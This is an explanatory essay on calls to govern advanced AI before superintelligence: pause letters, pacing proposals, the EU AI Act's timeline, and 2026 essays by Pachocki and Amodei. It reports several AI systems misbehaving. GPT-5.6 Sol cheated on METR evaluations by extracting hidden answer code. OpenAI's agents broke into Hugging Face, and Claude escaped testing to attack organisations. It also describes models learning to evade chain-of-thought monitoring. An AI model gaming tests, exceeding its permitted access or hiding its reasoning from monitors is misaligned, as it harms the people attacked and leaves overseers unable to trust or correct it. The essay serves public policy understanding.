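# Calls to plan for and manage advanced AI before it becomes superintelligent

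## What the public statements ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) state that advanced AI could transform life on this planet, and that people should therefore plan for it and manage it with "commensurate care and resources." This is number 20 of 23 principles published by the Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Researchers settled on the wording around a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. The principle does not specify who should do the planning, or by when.

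Six years later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted the sentence and added that nobody was planning or managing at that level. Since then, scientists, company chiefs, heads of government and, in 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies have signed further statements. These ask for quite different things, which press reports often confuse. Telling them apart takes a little background on how the technology works.

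### Training, computing power and the main terms

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable AI models at a given time and to the few companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. "Capability" means what a model can do, whether or not its developers intended it.

AI models acquire these abilities through training, not line-by-line programming. A model is a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, developers feed the model a stretch of text or computer code and have it predict what comes next. An algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this step for weeks or months. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the algorithm strengthens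 whatever tendencies led to high scores. Some developers then publish the finished parameters as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

All of this consumes computing power ("compute" for short), and more compute has fairly reliably bought better models. A larger budget pays for more parameters, more data and more practice. Researchers have found that prediction error then falls along a smooth curve, roughly

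L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

where C is the compute, L is the error, L₀ is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponent b is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable error by about 11%, and the next 11% would cost ten times as much again. That sounds like poor value. But modest gains in prediction have gone along with large gains in what models can do, presumably because predicting the next line of a proof well takes some grasp of the proof.

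The curve is an observed regularity, and it does not predict which skills will appear at which level of error. A developer can therefore budget for a training run quite precisely without knowing what the finished model will be able to do, which is one reason planning for AI is hard. Compute is useful to planners because it requires chips and electricity, which outsiders can count. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that tracking both could make international oversight workable. Better algorithms complicate this, since they get more capability out of the same chips.

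Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to the wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Institute's press release for the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks" instead, a lower threshold that AI would presumably reach sooner.

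Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives an example of failed alignment in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Safeguards are the tests, monitoring, security and access limits meant to prevent harm from a model. They matter even for a well-aligned model, because people can misuse it.

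Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. It was speculative in 2017, when the Asilomar signers asked for strict control measures on any system designed to do it. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry.

### Institutions, pacing and prohibition

One request is for regulators, testing bodies, reporting channels and treaties to be working before AI becomes superintelligent, because rules and institutions take time to set up. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made this request in 2023 when they proposed an international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body could operate for years without slowing AI developers down.

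Governments have mostly made requests of this kind. Leaders of 20 countries and of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), according to the copy that Finland's president published in September. They asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, and enable parties to verify that others are keeping an agreement. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN a year earlier, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross.

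Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capability grows without stopping development. Amodei describes it as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, confirm they have done so. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added speed limits to the plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that, under the proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This would slow the loop of self-improvement, but the company could presumably continue development without its newest model's help.

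The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development. Its signers, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, want the option to buy time. The letter asks for institutions to be set up in advance, rather than for pacing itself.

A pause goes further than pacing because it stops the training of more capable models for a set time. The standard example is the 2023 letter, whose signers wanted a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

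Finally, the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Unlike a pause, which ends on a set date, the ban would last until both conditions were met, which could take decades or never happen. It would cover only superintelligence, so companies could go on building AI for medicine or energy in the meantime. Some signers dislike the word "ban". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin, calls it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

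OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, doesn't fit neatly into one category. In it, Altman and Brockman ask for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to VandeHei and Allen, companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. The proposal partly resembles a conditional ban, and it differs from pacing because it limits the level of capability rather than the speed of development. But Altman and Brockman also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

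Reporters can easily confuse these requests because they are so similar. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that the staff urged Washington to slow AI down, when they had asked for the means to do so. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) described this request correctly. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) called the open-ended prohibition "a pause". VandeHei and Allen wrote that the companies were begging "to be slowed down or stopped" two days after Amodei had argued against stopping.

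The differences matter because an objection to one request may not apply to another. In a 2023 article, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. If they were right, that is a strong objection to prohibition, but they still proposed an inspectorate in the same article.

### The statements in order

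The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from 2023, is a single sentence that calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It recommends no policy, which probably helped it attract both academic critics of the AI companies and the companies' own chiefs. By July 2026 three of those chiefs, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that the three chiefs agreed on independent testing before release and a single US-led standards body, but disagreed about how much power the US government should hold. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

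The Paris Call of 9 November changed while states were still signing it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil-society signers. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI no longer appeared. The text also changed slightly, adding "verification" to the areas where the signers wanted immediate results.

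| Date | Statement | Who signed or wrote it | What they asked for | Of whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | *Asilomar AI Principles* | 5,720 people, many of them AI researchers | Care and resources in proportion to AI's effects | Nobody named |
| 22 March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | 27,565 people by May 2023, including Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk | A pause of at least six months in training models beyond GPT-4 | All AI labs, with governments as the fallback |
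| 22 May 2023 | *Governance of superintelligence* | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | Coordination, an international inspectorate, safety research | AI companies and governments |
| May 2023 | *Statement on AI Risk* | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman, Amodei and others | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Nobody named |
| September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Over 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations | International limits on AI by the end of 2026 | Governments |
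| 22 October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Over 800 public figures at launch | Prohibition until its two conditions hold | Nobody named |
| By 17 July 2026 | Three separate plans, compared by Constantin | Hassabis, Altman and Amodei | Independent testing before release, one standards body | Chiefly the US |
| 28 July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,134 company employees, soon 1,171 | An international effort to develop tools for pacing | US government |
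| 12 September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Amodei | Embedded evaluators, then coordination among democracies, then worldwide | AI companies and governments |
| 21 September 2026 | *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing, common standards, a possible international institution | Companies, governments, UN members |
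| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Leading AI companies | Voluntary self-policing | Themselves |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Nine states and nine companies on the later list | Common evaluation, accountability, incident reporting | Themselves |
| 30 November 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Amodei | A law with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits | US Congress |
| 30 November 2026 | *People must remain in control of the future* | Altman and Brockman | Shared limits on superintelligence relative to people | AI companies |
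| 30 November 2026 | Call for a global pact, reported by VandeHei and Allen | UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham, endorsed by Hassabis | Agreement that humans must always control AI | Governments |

The number of signatures is a poor guide to how much weight these statements carry. The Future of Life Institute has counted 134,015 signatures on its superintelligence statement, but members of the public can sign it, whereas every signer of *Pacing the Frontier* works at a frontier company. Who didn't sign may be more informative. Neither the United States nor China signed the September call or the Paris Call, and neither Google nor Meta signed the Paris Call.

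### December 2026 and the questions in dispute

As of December 2026, nobody has built superintelligence, but AI systems make breakthroughs in mathematics and have found a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. One OpenAI signer of *Pacing the Frontier* calls their software engineering superhuman. Amodei says progress began accelerating drastically around the summer of 2026, mainly because AI plays a growing part in building its successors. People who share that view think little time remains to create institutions that take years to build, while critics doubt either the urgency or the proposed remedy.

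Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI capabilities are growing, how much AI itself contributes to that growth, and whether safeguards are keeping up. People also disagree about whether one company or country can slow down alone if its rivals carry on, and whether those calling for restraints are credible when so many of them run or work for the companies that would be restrained. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped by established firms to protect themselves from competitors.

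## Why institutions should exist before the capability does

The argument for early preparation is mostly about timing. It has four steps:

1. Advanced AI could have very large effects, and some of them, such as a permanent loss of human control, would be hard or impossible to reverse.
2. Regulators, inspectorates and reliable tests take years to build.
3. AI capability can grow a great deal in those years.
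4. So people should start building before the danger is visible, because whoever waits for clear evidence may finish too late.

The argument for building institutions early applies even if superintelligence is neither close nor likely, as long as it might arrive in less time than it takes to get a rule or institution working. But the argument also assumes, without stating it, that people can prepare usefully for a danger whose details they don't yet know. Much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

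### From one sentence to a list of institutions

The Asilomar principle covers little more than the first step, partly because of how the conference adopted it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers collected existing views on how to manage AI, looked for overlap, and surveyed attendees before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups revised the list and sometimes produced several competing versions of one principle. The organisers then polled all participants on every version, and at least 90% supported each of the final 23 principles. This procedure favoured wording that almost nobody objected to, so a principle that named a regulator or a deadline would probably have failed.

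The next principle on the Future of Life Institute's list, number 21, is more useful to a planner. Under this principle, planning and mitigation should match a risk's "expected impact", which usually means how bad the outcome would be multiplied by how likely it is.

Even the people who signed disagreed about the downsides of preparation. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wanted AI researchers to plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, because they would still be in great shape if the worst never came. Dan Weld of the University of Washington also signed, but worried that talk of unlimited future capabilities implied that superhuman AI was imminent. He thought this would distract people from job losses and from terrorists using AI.

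California's legislature later endorsed all 23 principles in *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). The resolution calls them "guiding values" but creates no agency and imposes no duties.

By March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had concluded that the third step was no longer hypothetical. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that three years earlier most experts had thought AI with a convincing command of language was decades away. Then came GPT-4. The pause letter was meant to buy time for specific work. AI labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile developers and policymakers would set up:

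- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarking, to tell real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
- public funding for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and the signers replied that that time had come.

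Besides Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, the signers included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the physicist John Hopfield, the economist Daron Acemoglu and a few research scientists at DeepMind. But the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signers did not include the head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

No pause followed. A year later, Anthony Aguirre, who helps run the Institute, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had if anything sped up. He could point to more action by governments. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley in the UK, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because the EU had been working on its law since 2021. The letter also had a practical weakness. Its signers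 wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused to pause, but to enforce one, a government would have needed something like the regulators and compute tracking that the signers were still asking for.

The heads of the leading companies signed the extinction-risk statement, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May. *Statement on AI Extinction* notes that executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did. The chiefs of three rival companies thus publicly endorsed the first step of the argument. Their signatures are weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because they gave no probability, and someone can think extinction deserves priority whether its probability is 1% or 50%.

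Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had published *Governance of superintelligence* eight days earlier. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that, with such high stakes, "we can't just be reactive".

Their plan had three parts. The first was coordination among the leading developers, through either a joint project set up by major governments or an agreement to cap how much frontier capability grows each year. The cap is an early version of what Dario Amodei now calls pacing. The second was the international inspectorate, which would audit any project above a threshold of capability or compute, test whether it met safety standards, and restrict how widely its developer could deploy its systems. The third was technical research on how to make a superintelligence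 safe, which they called an open question.

OpenAI's leaders also suggested that companies could voluntarily adopt parts of what the inspectorate might one day require, and that individual countries could then do the same, so some of the requirements would be in effect before any treaty existed. OpenAI's leaders wanted to leave smaller models alone, including open-source ones, and to keep the inspectorate out of questions such as what an AI may say.

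They argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, partly because the benefits would be so great and partly because the cost of building it falls every year while the number of developers rises. This reasoning also somewhat weakens the case for their own inspectorate, because if the cost keeps falling, more projects will be able to reach dangerous capability without crossing a compute threshold.

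Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, put all four steps together. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several researchers at Chinese universities. They supported the third step with growth rates. Spending on training the leading models was tripling each year, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these come to about

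3 × 1.4 × 2.5 ≈ 10.5

times more effective compute per year, or roughly 130,000 times more over five years. Spending can't triple forever, of course. The paper estimated that technology companies had enough cash to scale up their latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which would allow tripling for four to six years. That is about as long as a major law can take.

Only an estimated 1–3% of publications on AI were about safety. Bengio and colleagues wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to require incident reporting, protect whistleblowers, monitor supercomputers, and give outside auditors deep access to models from the start of development. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Governments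 would also build the capacity to license or halt development of exceptionally capable systems before knowing whether they would need to use it.

The most interesting proposal is for strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still agree on such a rule, because sceptics would expect the requirements not to take effect. But it is hard to know when AI has reached a milestone. Bengio and colleagues concede that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, so they want wide safety margins and put the burden of proof on developers.

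### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act gives some idea of how long the second step can take. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) had to comply from 2 August 2025. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that enforcement of those duties could not begin until a year later. That was five years and three months after the proposal. The Commission's AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover.

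METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a measure that allows a rough comparison of the leading models along the way. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on software tasks and had models attempt the same ones. For each model they then fitted the curve

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and β sets how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the value of t at which the expression inside σ is zero and the probability of success is 50%. It measures how long a task takes people, not how long the model works on it.

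| Date | Stage of the AI Act | A leading model | Its 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | GPT-3 | Between 2 seconds and 3.5 minutes |
| March 2024 | Parliament passes it | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | About 3.6 minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models | GPT-5 | About 3.6 hours |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce them | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 11 hours, very uncertain |

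The range for GPT-3 is based on estimates for its predecessor, GPT-2, which Kwa and colleagues put at two seconds, and for the first GPT-4, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts at 3.5 minutes. On these figures, the horizon grew nearly 200-fold just between the Parliament's vote and the start of enforcement.

The last row needs the most caution. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure robust, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

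The horizons are based on a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter. The tasks are also tidier than real work and mostly involve software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with different statistical models and questions how useful the horizons are for measuring capability. Even if the latest figure were ten times too high, the horizon would still have grown almost 20-fold since the Parliament's vote.

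The models' capabilities also changed in kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the company's July models as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, under OpenAI's own risk framework. The Commission's officials can't have had such a model to examine in 2021. Their draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those during the negotiations, so the lead time for them was shorter than five years. This supports both sides of the debate over acting early. The original draft would have missed what now looks like the main source of risk, but because a law was already being negotiated, legislators could add the missing rules to it.

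The new powers took effect just after the first serious test of them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission wrote to both companies in October asking for more information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. However, the AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during tests. Europe may have finished its institution roughly on time but still lack authority over this kind of accident.

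An institution also needs more than legal powers to work. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has also postponed the law's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, more than seven years after the law was proposed.

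One law is a small sample, and this one is unusually broad. Narrower laws can move faster, but the faster ones have tended to require less. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, mainly requires frontier developers to disclose their safety practices.

### Why Amodei waited to ask for binding rules

Amodei resisted strict AI rules for years, even though slow lawmaking is a reason to write them early. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, explains why. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, or might itself act dangerously, but couldn't see what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. This is a case of the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei feared that a law written then would create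 pointless paperwork and miss the most important dangers.

His evidence comes from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. When the company sets itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, he writes, requirements that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. The 95% figure seems more like an impression than a measurement, but he is describing a problem the company has seen several times, under rules it wrote for itself and wanted to work. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law.

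Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Under these laws, developers would disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, and legislators could later use that evidence to target stricter rules. As recently as January, Amodei (2026) argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* for limited rules while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones.

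Five months later Amodei thought it did. The main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He now wants AI to be regulated like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each frontier model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

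Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied the essay, would apply these rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. This leaves out small firms and most academic work. Power over releases would not by itself have prevented the summer's break-ins, because the models involved were still in testing.

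Amodei's account is in tension with the fourth step of the argument. He waited for the danger to become visible before asking for binding rules, yet in the same essay he worries that policymakers are at least a year behind. He also notes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in this time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses. If he is right about how slowly Congress acts and how quickly AI could advance, waiting had a real downside. He would presumably reply that a stricter law in 2024 would have aimed at the wrong things, and Anthropic's experience with its own policy makes that plausible.

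Separating institutions from detailed rules makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Hiring experts, building test facilities, securing legal access to models and setting up incident reporting all take a long time, and most of this is useful whichever danger appears first. A list of required tests depends much more on the particular danger, and officials can write it later if they have the staff and legal authority. Bengio and colleagues' triggers, OpenAI's staged inspectorate and Amodei's wish to lay "the foundations to ramp up our response" all fit this approach.

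Amodei may still be too willing to wait in one case. He thinks the most powerful systems could soon look less like aircraft and more like weaponizable nuclear material, and that they might need much more aggressive regulation, but for now he doesn't want to get ahead of events. A long lead time for setting up institutions would do the most damage in this case, because the harm could be irreversible and the institutions would probably have to be international.

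### When preparation is worth the cost

Bengio and colleagues say that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". They don't put numbers on this, but the reasoning fits into a simple rule. Prepare if

p × f × L > C

where p is the chance of a disaster without preparation, f is the fraction of that chance which preparation removes, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of preparing. The left side is the loss that preparation can be expected to prevent. Suppose preparing costs 1 unit, the disaster would cost 100, and preparation would remove a fifth of the risk. Then preparing pays if p × 0.2 × 100 > 1, which is to say if p is above 5%.

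A threshold of 5% suits the advocates of early action, since someone who thinks disaster quite unlikely could still accept it. But it depends heavily on f:

| Fraction of the risk that preparation removes (f) | Preparation pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 20% |
| 0.01 | Never (the threshold is 100%) |

Amodei's 95% figure illustrates how easily f could fall. Suppose well-aimed rules would remove a fifth of the risk, but 95% of the effort goes into requirements that turn out not to matter. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, f drops from 0.2 to 0.01, and preparation isn't worthwhile even if disaster is certain. Critics who say that rules for unknown systems will be bad are in effect claiming that f is close to zero, or negative if the rules make things worse. They can agree with the 2023 signers about the size of the danger and still reject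 early regulation.

The other quantities are open to dispute as well. Yampolskiy's remark that people who over-prepare will still be in great shape amounts to setting C near zero. Weld's worry about distraction raises C, and so does any benefit that people lose if preparation slows AI down. Someone who sets L almost without limit because it includes human extinction can justify preparing at almost any p, however small. People should therefore be suspicious of the calculation when its result depends entirely on L. A very large L also doesn't justify a policy with a negative f, since it only magnifies the harm.

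The rule also leaves out timing, because it compares preparing with doing nothing, when the realistic alternative is usually to prepare later. Acting now beats waiting if

p × (f_now − f_later) × L > C_now − C_later

Waiting can raise f, the share of the risk that action removes, because people learn what the danger looks like. It can also reduce f to zero if the rules come into force after the disaster. Suppose that a disaster would cost 100 units, that acting now costs half a unit more than acting later, and that acting now would remove 20% of the risk. If acting later would still remove 15%, acting now is worthwhile only when p, the probability of disaster without action, is above 10%. If acting later would remove only 2%, the threshold falls to about 2.8%. Long lead times and fast capability growth make the second case more likely.

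Almost nobody has measured f for AI regulation, so the Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic will provide some of the first evidence. If the research exemption covers the break-ins, f for that kind of accident is close to zero under the AI Act, at least until legislators amend it. If the Commission can make both companies contain their test models better, drafting the Act early will have had a benefit that nobody had in mind in 2021.

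## Why company leaders and staff now want to slow development

People who argue for early institutions take the speed of AI progress as given and want preparation to start sooner. In 2026 many of the people who build frontier AI began asking for control over the speed itself, because AI had started to do AI research. Until recently, AI capability grew about as fast as money, chips and human researchers allowed. If AI takes over the research, each model can help produce a better one sooner, and a law that takes five years to write will fall much further behind the technology.

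Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company planned months of talks with governments, researchers and rivals about whether a slowdown could work in practice. By the end of July, employees across the industry had made a joint request.

### The employees' request

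*Pacing the Frontier* argues that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict well how much this would speed up progress, but AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Industry and governments might then need time to address new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for a coordinated slowdown don't exist yet.

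They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to slow down now, and they don't name a safe speed, specify the tools, or say who would decide when to use them. The tools would presumably include ways to check what rivals are training and how far they have automated their research, since a company that can't check has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down.

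People can sign the statement whether they want a slowdown now or only want the option of one later. Leo Gao of OpenAI seems to want one now, since he describes a "deadly race" and thinks companies must coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed more cautiously, to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that everyone else does too. An employee who privately favours slowing down may keep quiet if she assumes that her counterparts at rival companies disagree, and a public list of signatories makes that harder to assume. Schulman also wants the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

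The list grew from 1,171 names the day after the launch to over 1,300. The signers' comments are personal, though, and a signature doesn't commit the signer's employer to anything.

### Pachocki on the limits of alignment and monitoring

On 6 September, one of the signers, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, made a technical case for slowing down in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. If AI development stays on its current path, he expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the last three years.

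Pachocki worries that nobody fully understands what training produces. Developers repeat a simple optimisation step using an enormous amount of compute, and they can't fully describe the overall behaviour of the resulting system. He calls large training runs experiments, which sometimes surprise the people who run them. He adds that AI only needs to surpass people at enough things, not everything, to become very dangerous.

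Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. A model has goal alignment if it tries to do what people ask. It has value alignment if it also acts decently when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new, whether or not it believes anyone is watching. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. It is hard to achieve because developers can only train a model on some situations, and as models become more capable, they end up in situations less and less like the ones they were trained on.

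Developers mostly use two methods, and he sees a weakness in each:

- **Rewarding good conduct.** While a model practises tasks, another AI scores its actions against a written set of principles. This works well on average but is brittle in situations that the training didn't cover. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they respected a rule against manipulating people and still did other things that violated the spirit of their training.
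- **Choosing what the model learns from.** Developers can train a model on text that encourages good behaviour, or steer it towards the better-behaved parts of what it has read. But if they then train it hard to achieve difficult goals, it can learn to bend its principles to fit the goal, as people do when they rationalise.

Because there is no good theory of how a model will generalise, Pachocki thinks checking a model's alignment is arguably even more important than the methods for aligning it. OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring. Reasoning models work through a problem in written steps, the chain of thought, before they act, and staff and automated monitors can read these steps for signs of trouble. OpenAI rewards the outcome and tries not to reward or punish the steps, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

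Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing anything down. He hopes that researchers can overcome these problems, for instance by training monitors that look directly at a model's internal activity, but he expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident developers can be in their monitoring.

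He considers defence against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems. Some people will train agents to do harm, and those agents may go further than their operators intended. AI may also help someone engineer a pathogen. Defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures.

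The argument from defence is serious, but it depends on what other developers do. If all frontier developers slowed down, attackers would also wait longer for stronger models, and defenders would have less reason to hurry. Some defensive work doesn't require stronger models. Pachocki writes that there is a narrow window for using the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems, and people could do that during a slowdown. He himself warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness.

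He recommends directing automated research towards alignment and monitoring, and coordinating a slowdown when confidence in them falls short. He wants the companies' voluntary safety policies to become widely mandated minimum standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, because "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He writes that OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling if needed, but doesn't say what would trigger that.

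OpenAI meanwhile focuses its research on recursive self-improvement, because Pachocki believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He stresses that he doesn't think greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the research community as a whole. His position is uncomfortable but not contradictory, since he can keep up with competitors while supporting a limit that would slow everyone down. But his call has little effect unless somebody sets that limit.

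### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days later. An Anthropic employee had resigned days earlier, accusing the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Amodei's call to slow AI was a large change of position. In January, he had thought this fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*).

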